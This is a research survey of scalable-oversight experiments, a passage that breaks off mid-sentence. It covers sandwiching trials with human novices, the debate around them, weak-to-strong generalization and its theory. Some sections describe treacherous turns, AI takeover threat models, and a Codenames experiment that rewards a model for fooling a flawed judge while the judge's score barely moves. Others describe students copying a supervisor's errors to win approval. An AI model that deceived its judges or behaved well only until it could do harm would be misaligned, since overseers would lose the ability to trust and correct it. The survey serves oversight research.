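In the best model setting, the assistant wrote 20 separate chains of reasoning, a reward model picked one, and the assistant used it to answer. On MMLU, the assistant also saw five solved examples first. The expert figures are rough benchmarks. The MMLU figure is an earlier team's guess at how a committee of specialists would do, and the QuALITY figure comes from people working without a time limit.

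On both tasks, participants using the model scored higher than the participants or the model alone. With only 100 questions, chance could easily move a score of 78% by eight points in either direction. The 12-point gain in the MMLU vote, from 66% to 78%, is therefore borderline evidence of a real improvement, but the 36-point gain on QuALITY is far too large to be explained by chance.

The participants did more than copy the assistant's answers. On MMLU they asked for definitions and individual facts before asking about the whole question, and many learned to trust the assistant on history but not on arithmetic. One useful technique was to present each option as a separate true-or-false question, wiping the assistant's memory in between so it couldn't adjust a later answer to fit an earlier one. On QuALITY they asked for quotations, which they could search for in the text. The average conversation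 had 10.9 turns on MMLU and 6.3 on QuALITY.

### Two missing participants and a visible answer key

The table leaves out one person from each group. On their own, these two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, well above the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues could not rule out cheating but thought one was probably very good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Removing them was reasonable, since a sandwiching test needs judges who know less than the model. But the researchers chose whom to remove after seeing the scores, and they lost a chance to observe people the model might have failed to help.

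In a more serious departure from the procedure, participants saw the correct answer after every question, because the researchers wanted them to find out which strategies worked. The questions were so varied that one answer was unlikely to help with another, and accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. Still, participants never had to decide without an answer key when a method was reliable enough to use, which is part of a real supervisor's job.

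### Confident errors

The assistant raised the participants' confidence as well as their accuracy. On QuALITY, their average confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to their accuracy of 77%. On MMLU, their confidence rose from 54% to 80%, but their accuracy reached only 75%.

The weighted vote made this worse. For each option, it multiplied the probabilities that the four participants assigned to it, so if three people chose B with 42% confidence and the fourth chose C with 99%, C won easily. This is sensible if confident people are usually right, but on MMLU the vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions and was correct on only 81% of them. Those questions accounted for about 16 of its 22 errors. On QuALITY, about 11 of its 14 errors came with maximum confidence. Discarding the less confident answers would therefore have left most of the mistakes.

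One conversation shows how a careful participant could choose a wrong answer. The participant had to say which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. They asked about the experiment in general, then whether laissez-faire leadership had produced the most, then whether authoritarian leadership had, wiping the assistant's memory between questions. The assistant rejected both styles and spoke well of democratic or participative leadership each time. The participant chose "democratic", but the answer in the key was "authoritarian".

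The assistant had contradicted itself, ranking authoritarian leadership in the middle in one conversation and last in another. Noticing this might have made the participant less confident, but it wouldn't have revealed the right answer. Wiping the assistant's memory exposes errors that vary between conversations, but it offers little protection against errors the assistant makes every time. A model trained on the participant's answers could learn those consistent errors.

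### What the trial did not train

The trial tested whether novices can get good answers from a model that knows more than they do. Nobody trained a model on the participants' answers, so the trial provides no direct evidence on whether a model trained on novice judgements would learn the intended task or learn to satisfy its judges.

Bowman and colleagues acknowledged the limitation but thought that success under these simpler conditions would be nearly as informative as success in a full sandwiching test. If people can reliably get correct answers out of a model, they can probably use those answers to train it. This seems right when the answers are almost always correct, but it is much less clear when 22% are wrong and people were confident in most of the wrong ones. A model trained on those answers might learn to answer correctly despite the errors, or it might reproduce them, and the labels'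 78% accuracy isn't enough to tell which. Some of the errors also began as the assistant's own false claims, so a similar model would probably learn them easily.

The trial also used existing answer keys in place of live experts. This is adequate for multiple-choice questions, but it meant that nobody measured how well an expert could have done with the same assistant. Participants also had no way to get at knowledge that the assistant didn't provide when asked. Bowman and colleagues did not think their results justified using plain conversation to oversee more capable systems. They presented the trial as a baseline for better methods, such as debate between models, and as proof that researchers could begin this work with the models they had. Models have improved so much since 2022 that a leading one would no longer fall between novices and experts on these questions.

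### The business owner and the lawyer

Most of the objections to sandwiching came before the trial, in response to Cotra's proposal. Wentworth worried that people would produce impressive demonstrations by training models on human approval, since a model optimised to look good to human judges will also look good to investors and engineers. Sandwiching was the part of the proposal that addressed this danger, and Wentworth thought it was the most promising part. But Wentworth also estimated an 80% chance that solving the sandwiching problem in a way that carries over between subjects would require a major conceptual advance.

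Cotra replied that nobody yet knew whether the problem was hard, because so few people had worked on it. Wentworth answered that people have faced very similar problems for centuries, and gave the example of a business owner who doesn't know the law working on a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know the business. Together they will usually produce a worse contract than a business owner who is also an expert in contract law. Wentworth had seen the same thing happen between product designers and software engineers. In these cases the better-informed party is honest and wants to help, but still fails to convey some of what they know.

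Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested that the business owner might do as well as the expert after studying the relevant law for a year. A year is too long to spend on a contract, but AI systems might achieve something similar by dividing the work into small pieces for a huge number of assistants. Wentworth objected that this assumes the problem can be divided that way, and Cotra acknowledged this assumption.

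The analogy is persuasive about the difficulty of matching an expert, and the trial supports it, since assisted participants fell short of the expert estimates on both tasks. It is less persuasive as a reason to expect no progress, because participants could wipe the assistant's memory and ask again, which a business owner can't do with a lawyer. On MMLU they did so about twice per question on average.

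Another objection is that experts and novices may disagree without either being mistaken. One commenter imagined training a model on the judgements of people who oppose abortion and scoring it against the judgements of experts who support abortion rights. Success would be hard to define in that case. Sandwiching works only where everyone can accept the experts' verdict as correct, so exam questions suit it better than moral ones.

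### Yudkowsky and Hubinger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, commented on a draft of the proposal. Yudkowsky would have preferred work that found the medical knowledge inside GPT-3 and caused the model to use it. Adjusting a model's behaviour from outside leaves its reasoning opaque, and he thought this opacity would be fatal in a superhuman system.

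Yudkowsky nevertheless saw a useful test in sandwiching. Researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool easily fooled people, while it is still too weak to fool the people who check it. The check works only if the researchers don't make too many attempts and the system isn't too capable. The limit on attempts is a problem for the outer loop, because each time the experts grade a model and the researchers revise their method, a little of the experts' knowledge gets into the method. After enough rounds, the researchers may have found a procedure that happens to suit those particular experts and questions, even though no novice ever spoke to an expert.

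Hubinger worried that researchers would spend most of their time on the engineering needed to make a model useful for a particular job, and thought it might be better to work directly on getting models to answer honestly. Cotra feared that people working directly on honesty would mostly correct mistakes they could already see, whereas the interesting cases are those in which the model knows more than they do. Hubinger thought this was a good point and became more favourable to the proposal, but still expected a fair amount of wasted engineering.

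### Models that behave well until they can do harm

A sufficiently capable model might recognise that it is in training, behave well to get through it, and pursue other goals afterwards. Researchers call this a *treacherous turn*. Laypeople who train GPT-3 to give medical advice are unlikely to encounter one, so a method that works for them may fail without warning on a more capable system. The experts' final check would not catch this, because the model would behave just as well for them.

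Cotra conceded that this was a weakness and was very uncertain how far sandwiching would help. Part of the defence was that other practical research didn't address the problem directly either. Cotra also expected milder forms of treachery to appear before the dangerous ones, giving people experienced in supervising models more knowledgeable than themselves a chance to study the milder forms. And some of the risk from AI comes from more ordinary failures, such as rewarding the wrong thing, which sandwiching is designed to expose.

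A related difficulty is that once models surpass the best experts, nobody is left to form the top of the sandwich. Cotra hoped that methods that had worked at several levels of human skill would keep working a little beyond the highest. Researchers might also use hindsight, for example by comparing a stock-picking model trained on analysts' opinions with one trained on how the shares performed over the following year. Yudkowsky replied that anyone relying on such an extrapolation should first list the conditions that held in the experiment. For instance, the model may have been too weak to predict how people think, or the training may have put little pressure on it to find their mistakes.

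Cotra later published a much gloomier analysis of how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover, and a reader asked whether it meant abandoning sandwiching. Cotra was still fairly optimistic about it. The analysis was deliberately based on the assumption that developers would use naive methods. Cotra thought carefully designed methods might make a significant difference, and that sandwiching was a way to test them.

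### Why one success proves little

Suppose a team runs the full procedure, and the experts find that the model trained by novices has learned the intended task. The method of supervision may have corrected the novices' mistakes, or the model may never have discovered mistakes it could have exploited.

The second possibility is quite likely, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only behaviour that the program tries. A robot that never puts its hand between the camera and the object will never be rewarded for doing so, and may learn to grasp even if its evaluators were easy to fool. With the same judges, a larger model, a longer training run or a different random starting point might produce the opposite result. A single success therefore shows that the method can work, but not that it will keep working when a model tries a wider range of behaviour.

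Repeating the experiment many times would help, provided the researchers settle on their method beforehand instead of revising it after every result. But this is slow with human novices. Samuel Bowman, who led the 2022 trial, estimated that such an experiment usually takes several weeks to set up and that each question takes a participant at least tens of minutes. He considered *artificial sandwiching*, in which a deliberately weakened language model takes the novice's place and an experiment can run in a few hours.

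One drawback of the substitution is that the weak and strong models may have no conflicting aims if they are versions of the same chatbot. The weak model's best strategy is then to ask the strong one for the answer and accept it. Researchers may have to create the conflict, for example by instructing the strong model to argue for a wrong answer. One commenter also thought the idea risked losing the most interesting part of sandwiching, which is conveying to a model what the novice wants. The approach developed into experiments that train strong models on weak models' labels.

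### Paying a model to fool its judge

A project that began in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, took the substitution further by using simple computer programs as the judges. The researchers could then give each judge a known flaw and reward a model for exploiting it. If the model still learned the task, that would be much better evidence that the supervision method was sound.

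The task came from Codenames, a party game in which one player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words and away from others. A language model with seven billion parameters gave the clue for six good words and four bad ones. The partner was a fixed program that guessed words in order of how similar they were in meaning to the clue, and stopped when it hit a bad one. The true score was the number of good words it guessed before stopping.

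A perfect judge finds the bad word closest to the clue and counts how many good words are closer. A negligent judge overlooks some bad words. Suppose the clue is "ocean", the good words include "wave", "salt" and "ship", and one bad word is "whale". If the partner finds "whale" closest to "ocean", it guesses that first and the true score is zero. But a judge that overlooks "whale" might award three points. The researchers also built lazy judges, which checked only some of the good words, and biased judges, which misjudged how similar words were.

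They compared three ways of using a judge. In the basic version, the judge estimated the score unaided. In the second, which they called consultancy, the model also listed the words its clue was meant to suggest, and the judge decided whether the partner would guess them all. In the third, a second model criticised the clue, with each criticism naming a bad word that the partner would supposedly choose before one of the intended words. The judge only had to decide whether any criticism was valid.

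The reward for fooling the judge was an extra term in the training score:

R = J + α(J − P).

J is the flawed judge's score, P is the score a perfect judge would give, and α sets the strength of the incentive. Suppose the flawed judge gives three points to both an honest clue that deserves three and a deceptive clue that deserves two. Ordinary training, with α at zero, rewards them equally. With α at 0.375, the honest clue still earns 3 but the deceptive one earns 3.375. If the judge has no flaw, J equals P and the incentive has no effect.

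The incentive worked well in the basic version, even with a judge who overlooked only one of the four bad words. At an α of 0.375, the true score fell by about 0.65 words per clue, but the judge's score fell by only about 0.05, so someone watching only the judge's score would hardly have noticed the decline. Under the formula, these changes raise the reward by about 0.175, because the much larger gap between approval and true quality outweighs the small loss of approval.

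Fooling the judge was much harder when the model had to list its intended words. The researchers had to set α to 0.75 and use a judge who overlooked two bad words to lower the true score by about 0.3, and the judge's score again fell by about 0.05. The version with criticisms was similarly hard to exploit. Having to name particular words seems to have left the model fewer ways to mislead.

When the method didn't correct a flaw in the judge, models trained without any extra incentive tended to stop improving at the real task while the judge's score kept rising. With the incentive, the true score rose at first and then fell. The models apparently learned the task while that was the easiest way to satisfy the judge, and then began to exploit the flaw. A team that stopped training early could have mistaken the flawed judge for a reliable one.

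Some of the experiment's other successes followed from its design. Consultancy, which listed the intended words, completely corrected for a lazy judge because the judge no longer had to go through the good words. Criticisms likewise corrected for a negligent judge, who no longer had to go through the bad ones. With a perfect judge, both methods did worse than the basic version, despite training for twice as many steps. The basic version reached about 3.3 good words per clue, compared with 3.1 for consultancy and 2.95 for criticism. However, the judge made about nine comparisons per clue in the basic version, but only 4.5 in consultancy and just over two with criticisms.

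The incentive needs a perfect judge to supply P, so researchers can use it only on tasks where they already have the right answers. Even there, whether a model exploits a flaw depends on how well it searches. When the researchers replaced the language model with a program that sampled many clues and kept the one with the highest reward, it exploited the judges more than the model had under comparable pressure. They suspected it was exploiting random quirks in the similarity scores.

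Neither consultancy nor criticism helped a biased judge. With both methods, the judge doesn't have to find things to compare but still has to make the final comparison, which a biased judge gets wrong. The researchers thought that using several judges might help if their biases differed. If people tend to share a bias, the method would have to reward the model for correcting it, which the researchers considered difficult.

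## Small models in the place of the novice

A small language model can take the novice's place, and a larger model can then train on its answers. In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI published the first large experiment of this kind, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained large models on labels from much smaller ones and scored the large models against the correct answers. Bowman and colleagues' trial, a year earlier, did not include this training step.

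### Three training runs

Each task takes three runs of *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In the first run, the researchers fine-tune a small model on correct answers. It becomes the weak supervisor and labels a fresh set of examples. In the second, they fine-tune a large model, the strong student, on those labels and nothing else. In the third, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, and its score serves as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered then places the student between the other two:

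PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

In a side experiment on recognising photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that got 56.6% of the test images right. A much better vision model scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so the better model's PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42. A less capable student scored only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was higher, at 0.58, because it scored only 63.7% with correct labels. PGR measures how much of a student's potential gain over its supervisor survives the bad labels, so a higher PGR does not mean that the student's work is better.

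In the main experiments, supervisors and students all came from the GPT-4 family and had learned to continue text but not to act as assistants. The largest took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. With no human participants, the researchers could try many methods quickly, but they also checked those methods against the correct answers many times. Such repeated checking can leak expert knowledge through the outer loop of a sandwiching test. As a precaution, they kept GPT-4 itself and about half of the language tasks out of this development work.

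### Language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling

The language tasks came from 22 standard datasets covering ethics, common sense, sentiment, logical inference and other subjects. The researchers turned every question into a choice between two answers and balanced the answers so that guessing would score 50%. Students scored higher than their supervisors in almost every case. When a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, trained GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the performance gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR was only about 25%.

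In chess, the models had to give the best first move in puzzles from the website Lichess. PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest supervisors, and it fell as the student grew. Fine-tuning on the weak labels made some large students worse at the puzzles than they were without any fine-tuning.

The last task was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred, using comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. Plain training usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues read their combined results as evidence that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

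The "correct" answers in this task were human ratings. A student with a PGR of 1 would have avoided the small model's mistakes and learned what people approve of, including any mistakes those people made. In the vault argument's terms, that student would be a human simulator. The low figures are still bad news, because they show students failing to overcome even a small model's errors, but a high figure would not have been evidence that students had learned the intended task.

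Different remedies helped with different tasks. For chess, the researchers used a chain of supervisors. The small model trained a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next. This raised PGR, especially for the largest students, but helped little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to continue the chatbot conversations, without showing it which replies people had preferred. This added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to PGR, perhaps because it made the relevant features of a reply more prominent inside the model.

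### The confidence loss

The largest improvement on the language tasks came from a change to the loss. Plain training penalizes the student whenever it disagrees with a label. Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn the intended task without also learning the supervisor's mistakes, so they added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer.

Suppose the question is whether a statement is true. Let w be the probability the supervisor gives to "true", and let h be the student's current answer rounded to 1 for true or 0 for false. The new loss trains the student towards a mixture of the two:

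target = (1 − α) × w + α × h.

If the supervisor gives the statement a 0.3 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.8, plain training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident in it. If the student had leaned towards false, the target would have been 0.075, and the student would have become more confident in that answer instead.

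The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Early in training, the student learns almost entirely from the weak labels, which presumably give it an idea of the task before its own predictions start to count. As a safeguard in the rounding, the researchers set the cut-off so that exactly half of each batch of examples counted as true, which matches the balanced datasets. This made a difference in only a few settings. It requires knowing roughly how common each answer is, and it is practical only when there are few possible answers.

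The confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On many datasets, that student recovered almost the whole gap. But the loss made smaller students slightly worse, and it sometimes reduced performance when the supervisor and student were close in size.

Nothing in the formula measures whether an answer is true. The method works to the extent that the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree, which is very likely when GPT-4 learns from a model trained with a tiny fraction of its computing power. If a student had learned a common misconception from its training text, the same loss would make it more confident in that misconception. Later methods have raised PGR further, often by deciding which weak labels to trust. *Trust Functions* (2026), which describes one of these methods, warns that confidently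 wrong labels can destabilise a student's training when the test material differs from the training material.

### What the students copied

If a student had unlimited weak labels and fitted them perfectly, it would reproduce its supervisor exactly and its PGR would be zero. Any gain over the supervisor therefore depends on the student fitting the labels imperfectly. Burns and colleagues looked for signs of copying in several ways.

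On reward modelling, when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had seen every example once. The student seems to have been learning regularities in the supervisor's mistakes. It could not have been memorising examples it had seen repeatedly, which is how models usually overfit. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment instead of training to the end would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. The models trained to fool a flawed judge at Codenames also learned the task first and the judge's flaw later.

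Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor gave the same answer. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 of 100 questions right. A student that answers every question correctly agrees with it on 70, while an exact copy agrees on all 100. A student that agrees on 80 must share at least ten of its errors. With plain training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some mistakes. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mostly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a handful of settings, students agreed with the correct answers more often than with their supervisor, which is the study's best evidence that a student can learn the task instead of just imitating its supervisor.

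Larger students copied fewer of the small models' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Their knowledge may have protected them, since a model that is confident in the right answer is harder to train away from it. In that case, more capable models should be safer to train on people's labels. Alternatively, the errors may have been hard for the larger students to reproduce because they were unfamiliar. That protection may disappear with human errors, which appear throughout a model's training text.

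The experiments with "Alice" and "Bob" left open whether a model fine-tuned only on flawed labels would still represent the truth. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students on weak labels alone, then used correct answers to fit a probe to the students' internal activity. The probe averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for one fitted before the fine-tuning and 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct answers. Training on flawed labels had made the truth easier to read from the students' internal activity, though fitting the probe still required correct answers.

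### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues made artificial supervisors to test how much the kind of error matters. Each supervisor was a simple classifier given only some of the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for a set of science questions. The student was the same sort of classifier but had access to all the features, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring those the supervisor lacked. The student barely improved on its supervisor. When the labels were equally inaccurate but the errors were random, the student did far better than its labels.

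In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels. It removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, like the judge-predicting model in the example of the 1,000 questions.

They then changed labels in the language datasets while keeping the number of errors the same. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students learned the pattern quickly. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. A real small model's errors produced a result between these two, with a period of improvement followed by a period of copying. Results varied so much that label accuracy alone was a poor guide to what the student would learn.

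In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a line to every question that revealed the supervisor's label, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" Average PGR fell to 0.002 with plain training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The 0.046 figure has a margin of error of 0.108, so it is indistinguishable from zero, although the confidence loss did help on several individual tasks.

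The students had as much knowledge of the subject as before, but it did not stop them from repeating the stated opinion once that was an easier way to match the labels. The confidence loss probably failed because, once a student has learned to repeat the opinion, that opinion becomes its own answer, which the loss then reinforces. Ordinary datasets don't print the judge's verdict beside each question, but a model that could predict the verdict from the question would be in nearly the same position.

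### Reasons for caution about human judges

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. They called the first *imitation saliency*. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from what people have written. The student models in the experiment had learned nothing comparable about the small models that supervised them. Copying the supervisor may therefore have been much harder for them than it would be for a model trained on human labels. GPT-4 is now far behind the leading models, so this objection is probably stronger than it was in 2023.

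A later experiment supports the idea that familiarity matters. *ErrOPD* (2026) studies a method in which a student produces its own answers and learns to make them more like its supervisor's. The supervisor made a particular error that the researchers could track. Students that already made the error in at least 0.11% of their answers reached at least half the supervisor's rate within 42 training steps. A student that did not make the error before training did not learn it. The threshold lay between 0.05% and 0.11% for one student and between 0.09% and 0.33% for another. Models trained on human writing probably make many typical human errors in more than 0.1% of their answers.

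A student may learn an error from its supervisor even if it never made that error before. In another of the *ErrOPD* experiments, a student tended to run past the end of a list, and the supervisor sometimes ended lists too early. Training stopped the student from running on but also taught it to stop too early. A supervisor without this fault corrected the student just as well and didn't teach it to stop too early.

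The second reason was *pretraining leakage*. The GPT-4 models were trained on a great deal of human text, which probably included discussions of many of the test questions or very similar ones. The weak labels may only have had to draw out answers that were already in a student's training data. With five solved examples, the largest models did almost as well on many of the tasks as they did after fine-tuning on correct answers. A superhuman model's most valuable knowledge might appear nowhere in human writing, and weak labels might be much worse at drawing it out.

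The AlexNet experiment partly answers this objection. Its students had learned from images without labels naming the objects, yet they recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. However, the task was simple, and researchers could fit only a thin layer on top of fixed features.

A third difference, which Burns and colleagues listed as future work, is that their students learned from a fixed set of labels and could not search for outputs that the supervisor would wrongly approve. The robot hand found its trick because it could try actions and learn from the rewards. The reward-modelling experiment stopped before the reinforcement learning stage, so it didn't test whether a program could learn to exploit a reward model trained on weak labels.

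### Why a student can beat its supervisor

It may seem odd that a model can learn more than its labels contain. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions it must. Their theorem concerns predictions of numbers, with error measured as the average squared distance from the truth. It uses the *misfit*, which is the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels after training:

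student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

Suppose a supervisor estimates house prices in thousands of dollars. It starts 3 too high on every house, then adds 4 if the house number is even and subtracts 4 if it is odd. House numbers are unrelated to true prices. The supervisor is 7 too high on half the houses and 1 too low on the other half, so its average squared error is (49 + 1) / 2 = 25. The student can't use house numbers, so it matches the labels best by estimating every price 3 too high, which gives an average squared error of 9. Its estimates differ from every label by 4, so the misfit is 16. The student's error equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit, 25 − 16 = 9.

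The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The student's final predictions are the closest match to the supervisor's labels among all the predictions it can express. If the truth is also one of these, the supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

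This result depends on several assumptions. The student must be able to express the truth exactly and must find the best possible fit to the labels. Its possible predictions must also form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two is also possible. The set is convex when researchers train only the last layer of a network, but generally not when they train all of it. Charikar and colleagues also proved a looser version, with extra error terms, for a student that can only approximate the truth and is trained on a limited number of labels.

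On artificial data, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. The idea was also tested on predictions of molecular properties. On one dataset, with eight supervisors of different sizes, it correctly predicted that the best student would come from the supervisor with the lowest value of its own error minus the misfit. That student's error was 1.07, but the strict formula allows at most 0.90. The students of all eight supervisors had larger errors than the strict formula allows, so the extra terms matter in practice.

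The example also shows that, on this explanation, the student beats its supervisor because there is something it can't learn. If it could use house numbers, it would match the labels perfectly, the misfit would be zero and its error would be 25. The theorem is therefore no reassurance about a model that can represent both the truth and its judge's mistakes, which is the kind of model that the warning about imitation saliency concerns.

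Later work has relaxed the assumptions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification, the kind of task Burns and colleagues used, with an extra error term when the set of the student's possible predictions is not convex. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, did not require convexity or a student that can express the truth, and looked at average results over many possible training runs. Supervisors trained on different samples of data would make somewhat different mistakes, and a student improves on its supervisor when its predictions come close to the average of such supervisors' predictions.

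This average smooths out the quirks of individual supervisors but keeps the mistakes they would all make. A student that matches the average would outperform its actual supervisor and have a positive PGR while repeating every shared mistake. For human judges, the equivalent model would predict what a typical novice would say when judging carefully.

### Which errors a student inherits

In most recent theory, students filter out a supervisor's noise but inherit its blind spots. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses linear models and finds that a student can suppress the erratic part of its supervisor's errors. But if the supervisor lacks a feature needed for the task, matching its labels forces the student to give up information it could have learned, which immediately limits its performance.

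How much a student gains from filtering depends on the setting. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied simple two-layer networks in which the student is wider than its supervisor. In the most favourable case, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error to a tenth reduces the student's to a hundredth. They also identified conditions in which the student doesn't improve on its supervisor.

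Training a student model on more of its supervisor's labels can make it worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a supervisor and student that are linear models of the same kind, trained in the same way until they fit their data exactly. The student can still outperform the supervisor, but only with an intermediate number of labels. With too few it learns little, and with too many it has enough information to reproduce the supervisor's noise. The paper cites a large study of language models that found the same pattern, with additional labels eventually eliminating the student's advantage. Collecting more ratings from the same novices could therefore be counterproductive.

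*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes one way a student could learn something about the task that its supervisor doesn't know. Photographs of dogs can illustrate the paper's model. The supervisor can recognise a dog's face but not its tail, so it can only guess when a photograph shows just the tail. When both are visible, it labels the photograph correctly because of the face. From these photographs, the student learns that a tail also means a dog. It can then recognise dogs in the photographs where its supervisor was guessing.

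Here the student does learn the task from a judge who can't do all of it, but it needs many examples with both features, and further training can undo the gain. With abundant data, the student corrected the labels early in training, but when Oh and colleagues kept training it until it fitted every label, its error rose back to nearly the supervisor's. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a related result for reward models. If a network has already learned features for several tasks, labels from a weak specialist in one of them can be enough to pick out the right feature, and the network keeps its other abilities.

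Much of the theory also assumes that the examples are representative. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that in practice both the supervisor and the unlabelled examples often have systematic biases. In the dog example, a supervisor that relied on grass in the background would teach the student to rely on it too, unless enough photographs showed dogs indoors and had the right label.

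*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a supervisor's accuracy is not enough to predict which errors a student will filter out. One example compares two cases. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both cases, and their errors are spread in the same way. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the larger part of the supervisors' error.

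Developers can't find this out by comparing the student's predictions with the labels either. Suppose that in the earlier example even-numbered houses really are worth 4 more and odd-numbered ones 4 less, because the even side of the street gets the sun. The supervisor gives the same labels as before, but they are now wrong only by a constant 3, so its error is 9. The student also makes the same predictions as before, but its error is now 25 because it ignores the real effect of the sun. The misfit between the student and the labels is 16 in both cases, but it reduced the error by 16 in the first case and increases it by 16 in the second.

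Li and Cai prove that this ambiguity can persist even with unlimited unlabelled data. In their example, a student trained on one supervisor's labels does either better than the supervisor by 3 or worse by 1, and a developer without correct answers can't tell which. They also show that a limited number of correct answers can resolve the ambiguity.

### Reading a positive PGR

A positive PGR shows that the student avoided some of its supervisor's mistakes, but filtering out noise can produce the same number without the student learning the task. A given PGR is stronger evidence of learning when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is wider. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the PGR is 0.8, the student scores 84%. Even if it is right wherever the supervisor is right, it must also be right on 24 of the 40 questions in every hundred that the supervisor got wrong. With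 a PGR of 0.1, it scores 63% and must be right on only three of those 40. The language results with the confidence loss are therefore much stronger evidence than the reward-modelling results, at least when the gap is wide.

PGR becomes unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is narrow. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a test on 500 mathematics problems in which the supervisor scored 11.4% and the ceiling was 19.6%. With so few problems, chance can move each score by about three points in either direction, which is more than a third of the gap.

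PGR can also become meaningless when the supervisor outperforms the model that is meant to be stronger. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one supervisor scored 89.4% on a test of ethical judgement, but the supposedly stronger model scored only 86.5% when trained on correct answers. A student that scored 88% would be worse than its supervisor and still have a PGR of 0.48, because both differences in the formula are negative. The paper rightly treats PGR as invalid in such cases.

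Looking directly at the questions the supervisor got wrong is more informative. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) did this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using openly available models and 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI study. The four supervisors had between one and three billion parameters, and the three students, trained with the confidence loss, had between seven and nine billion.

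| Model | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1 |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5 |
| Student trained on correct answers | 86.3 |

The PGR is 3.3 / 7.1, or about 0.46. On questions where the supervisor was wrong but the student trained on correct answers was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. It therefore avoided most of the supervisor's mistakes that it was capable of avoiding, but repeated more than a quarter of them. It also got 42.2% right where the supervisor was right and the student trained on correct answers was wrong, so it learned some things from the supervisor that the other student did not learn from correct labels. The ceiling in the PGR formula is therefore not a true maximum.

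Goel and colleagues also found that students gained less when their mistakes already resembled the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, though it weakened to −0.35 after they allowed for differences in accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 language models, the more capable models made mistakes more similar to one another's. If this trend continues, a student may recognise fewer of the judge's errors when the judge is another model instead of a human. Neither Goel and colleagues nor the OpenAI team measured how closely people's mistakes resemble those of models trained on their writing, which is the similarity that matters for human judges.

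## Correcting weak labels with what the strong model already knows

The confidence loss lets a student keep its own answer when a weak label contradicts it. If the student is usually right in such cases, developers could rely mainly on what it already knows and treat the weak labels as hints, or do without them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) did without them by fine-tuning pretrained models, which had not been trained on people's ratings, on labels the models had produced themselves.

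### Labels that predict one another

Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together. Suppose the task is to mark 2,000 claims as true or false. The model sees all the claims but one with their current labels and gives a probability for the label on the remaining claim. Repeating this for every claim and adding up the logarithms gives the set's *mutual predictability*, which is high when all the labels follow a single rule that the model recognises. The full score is

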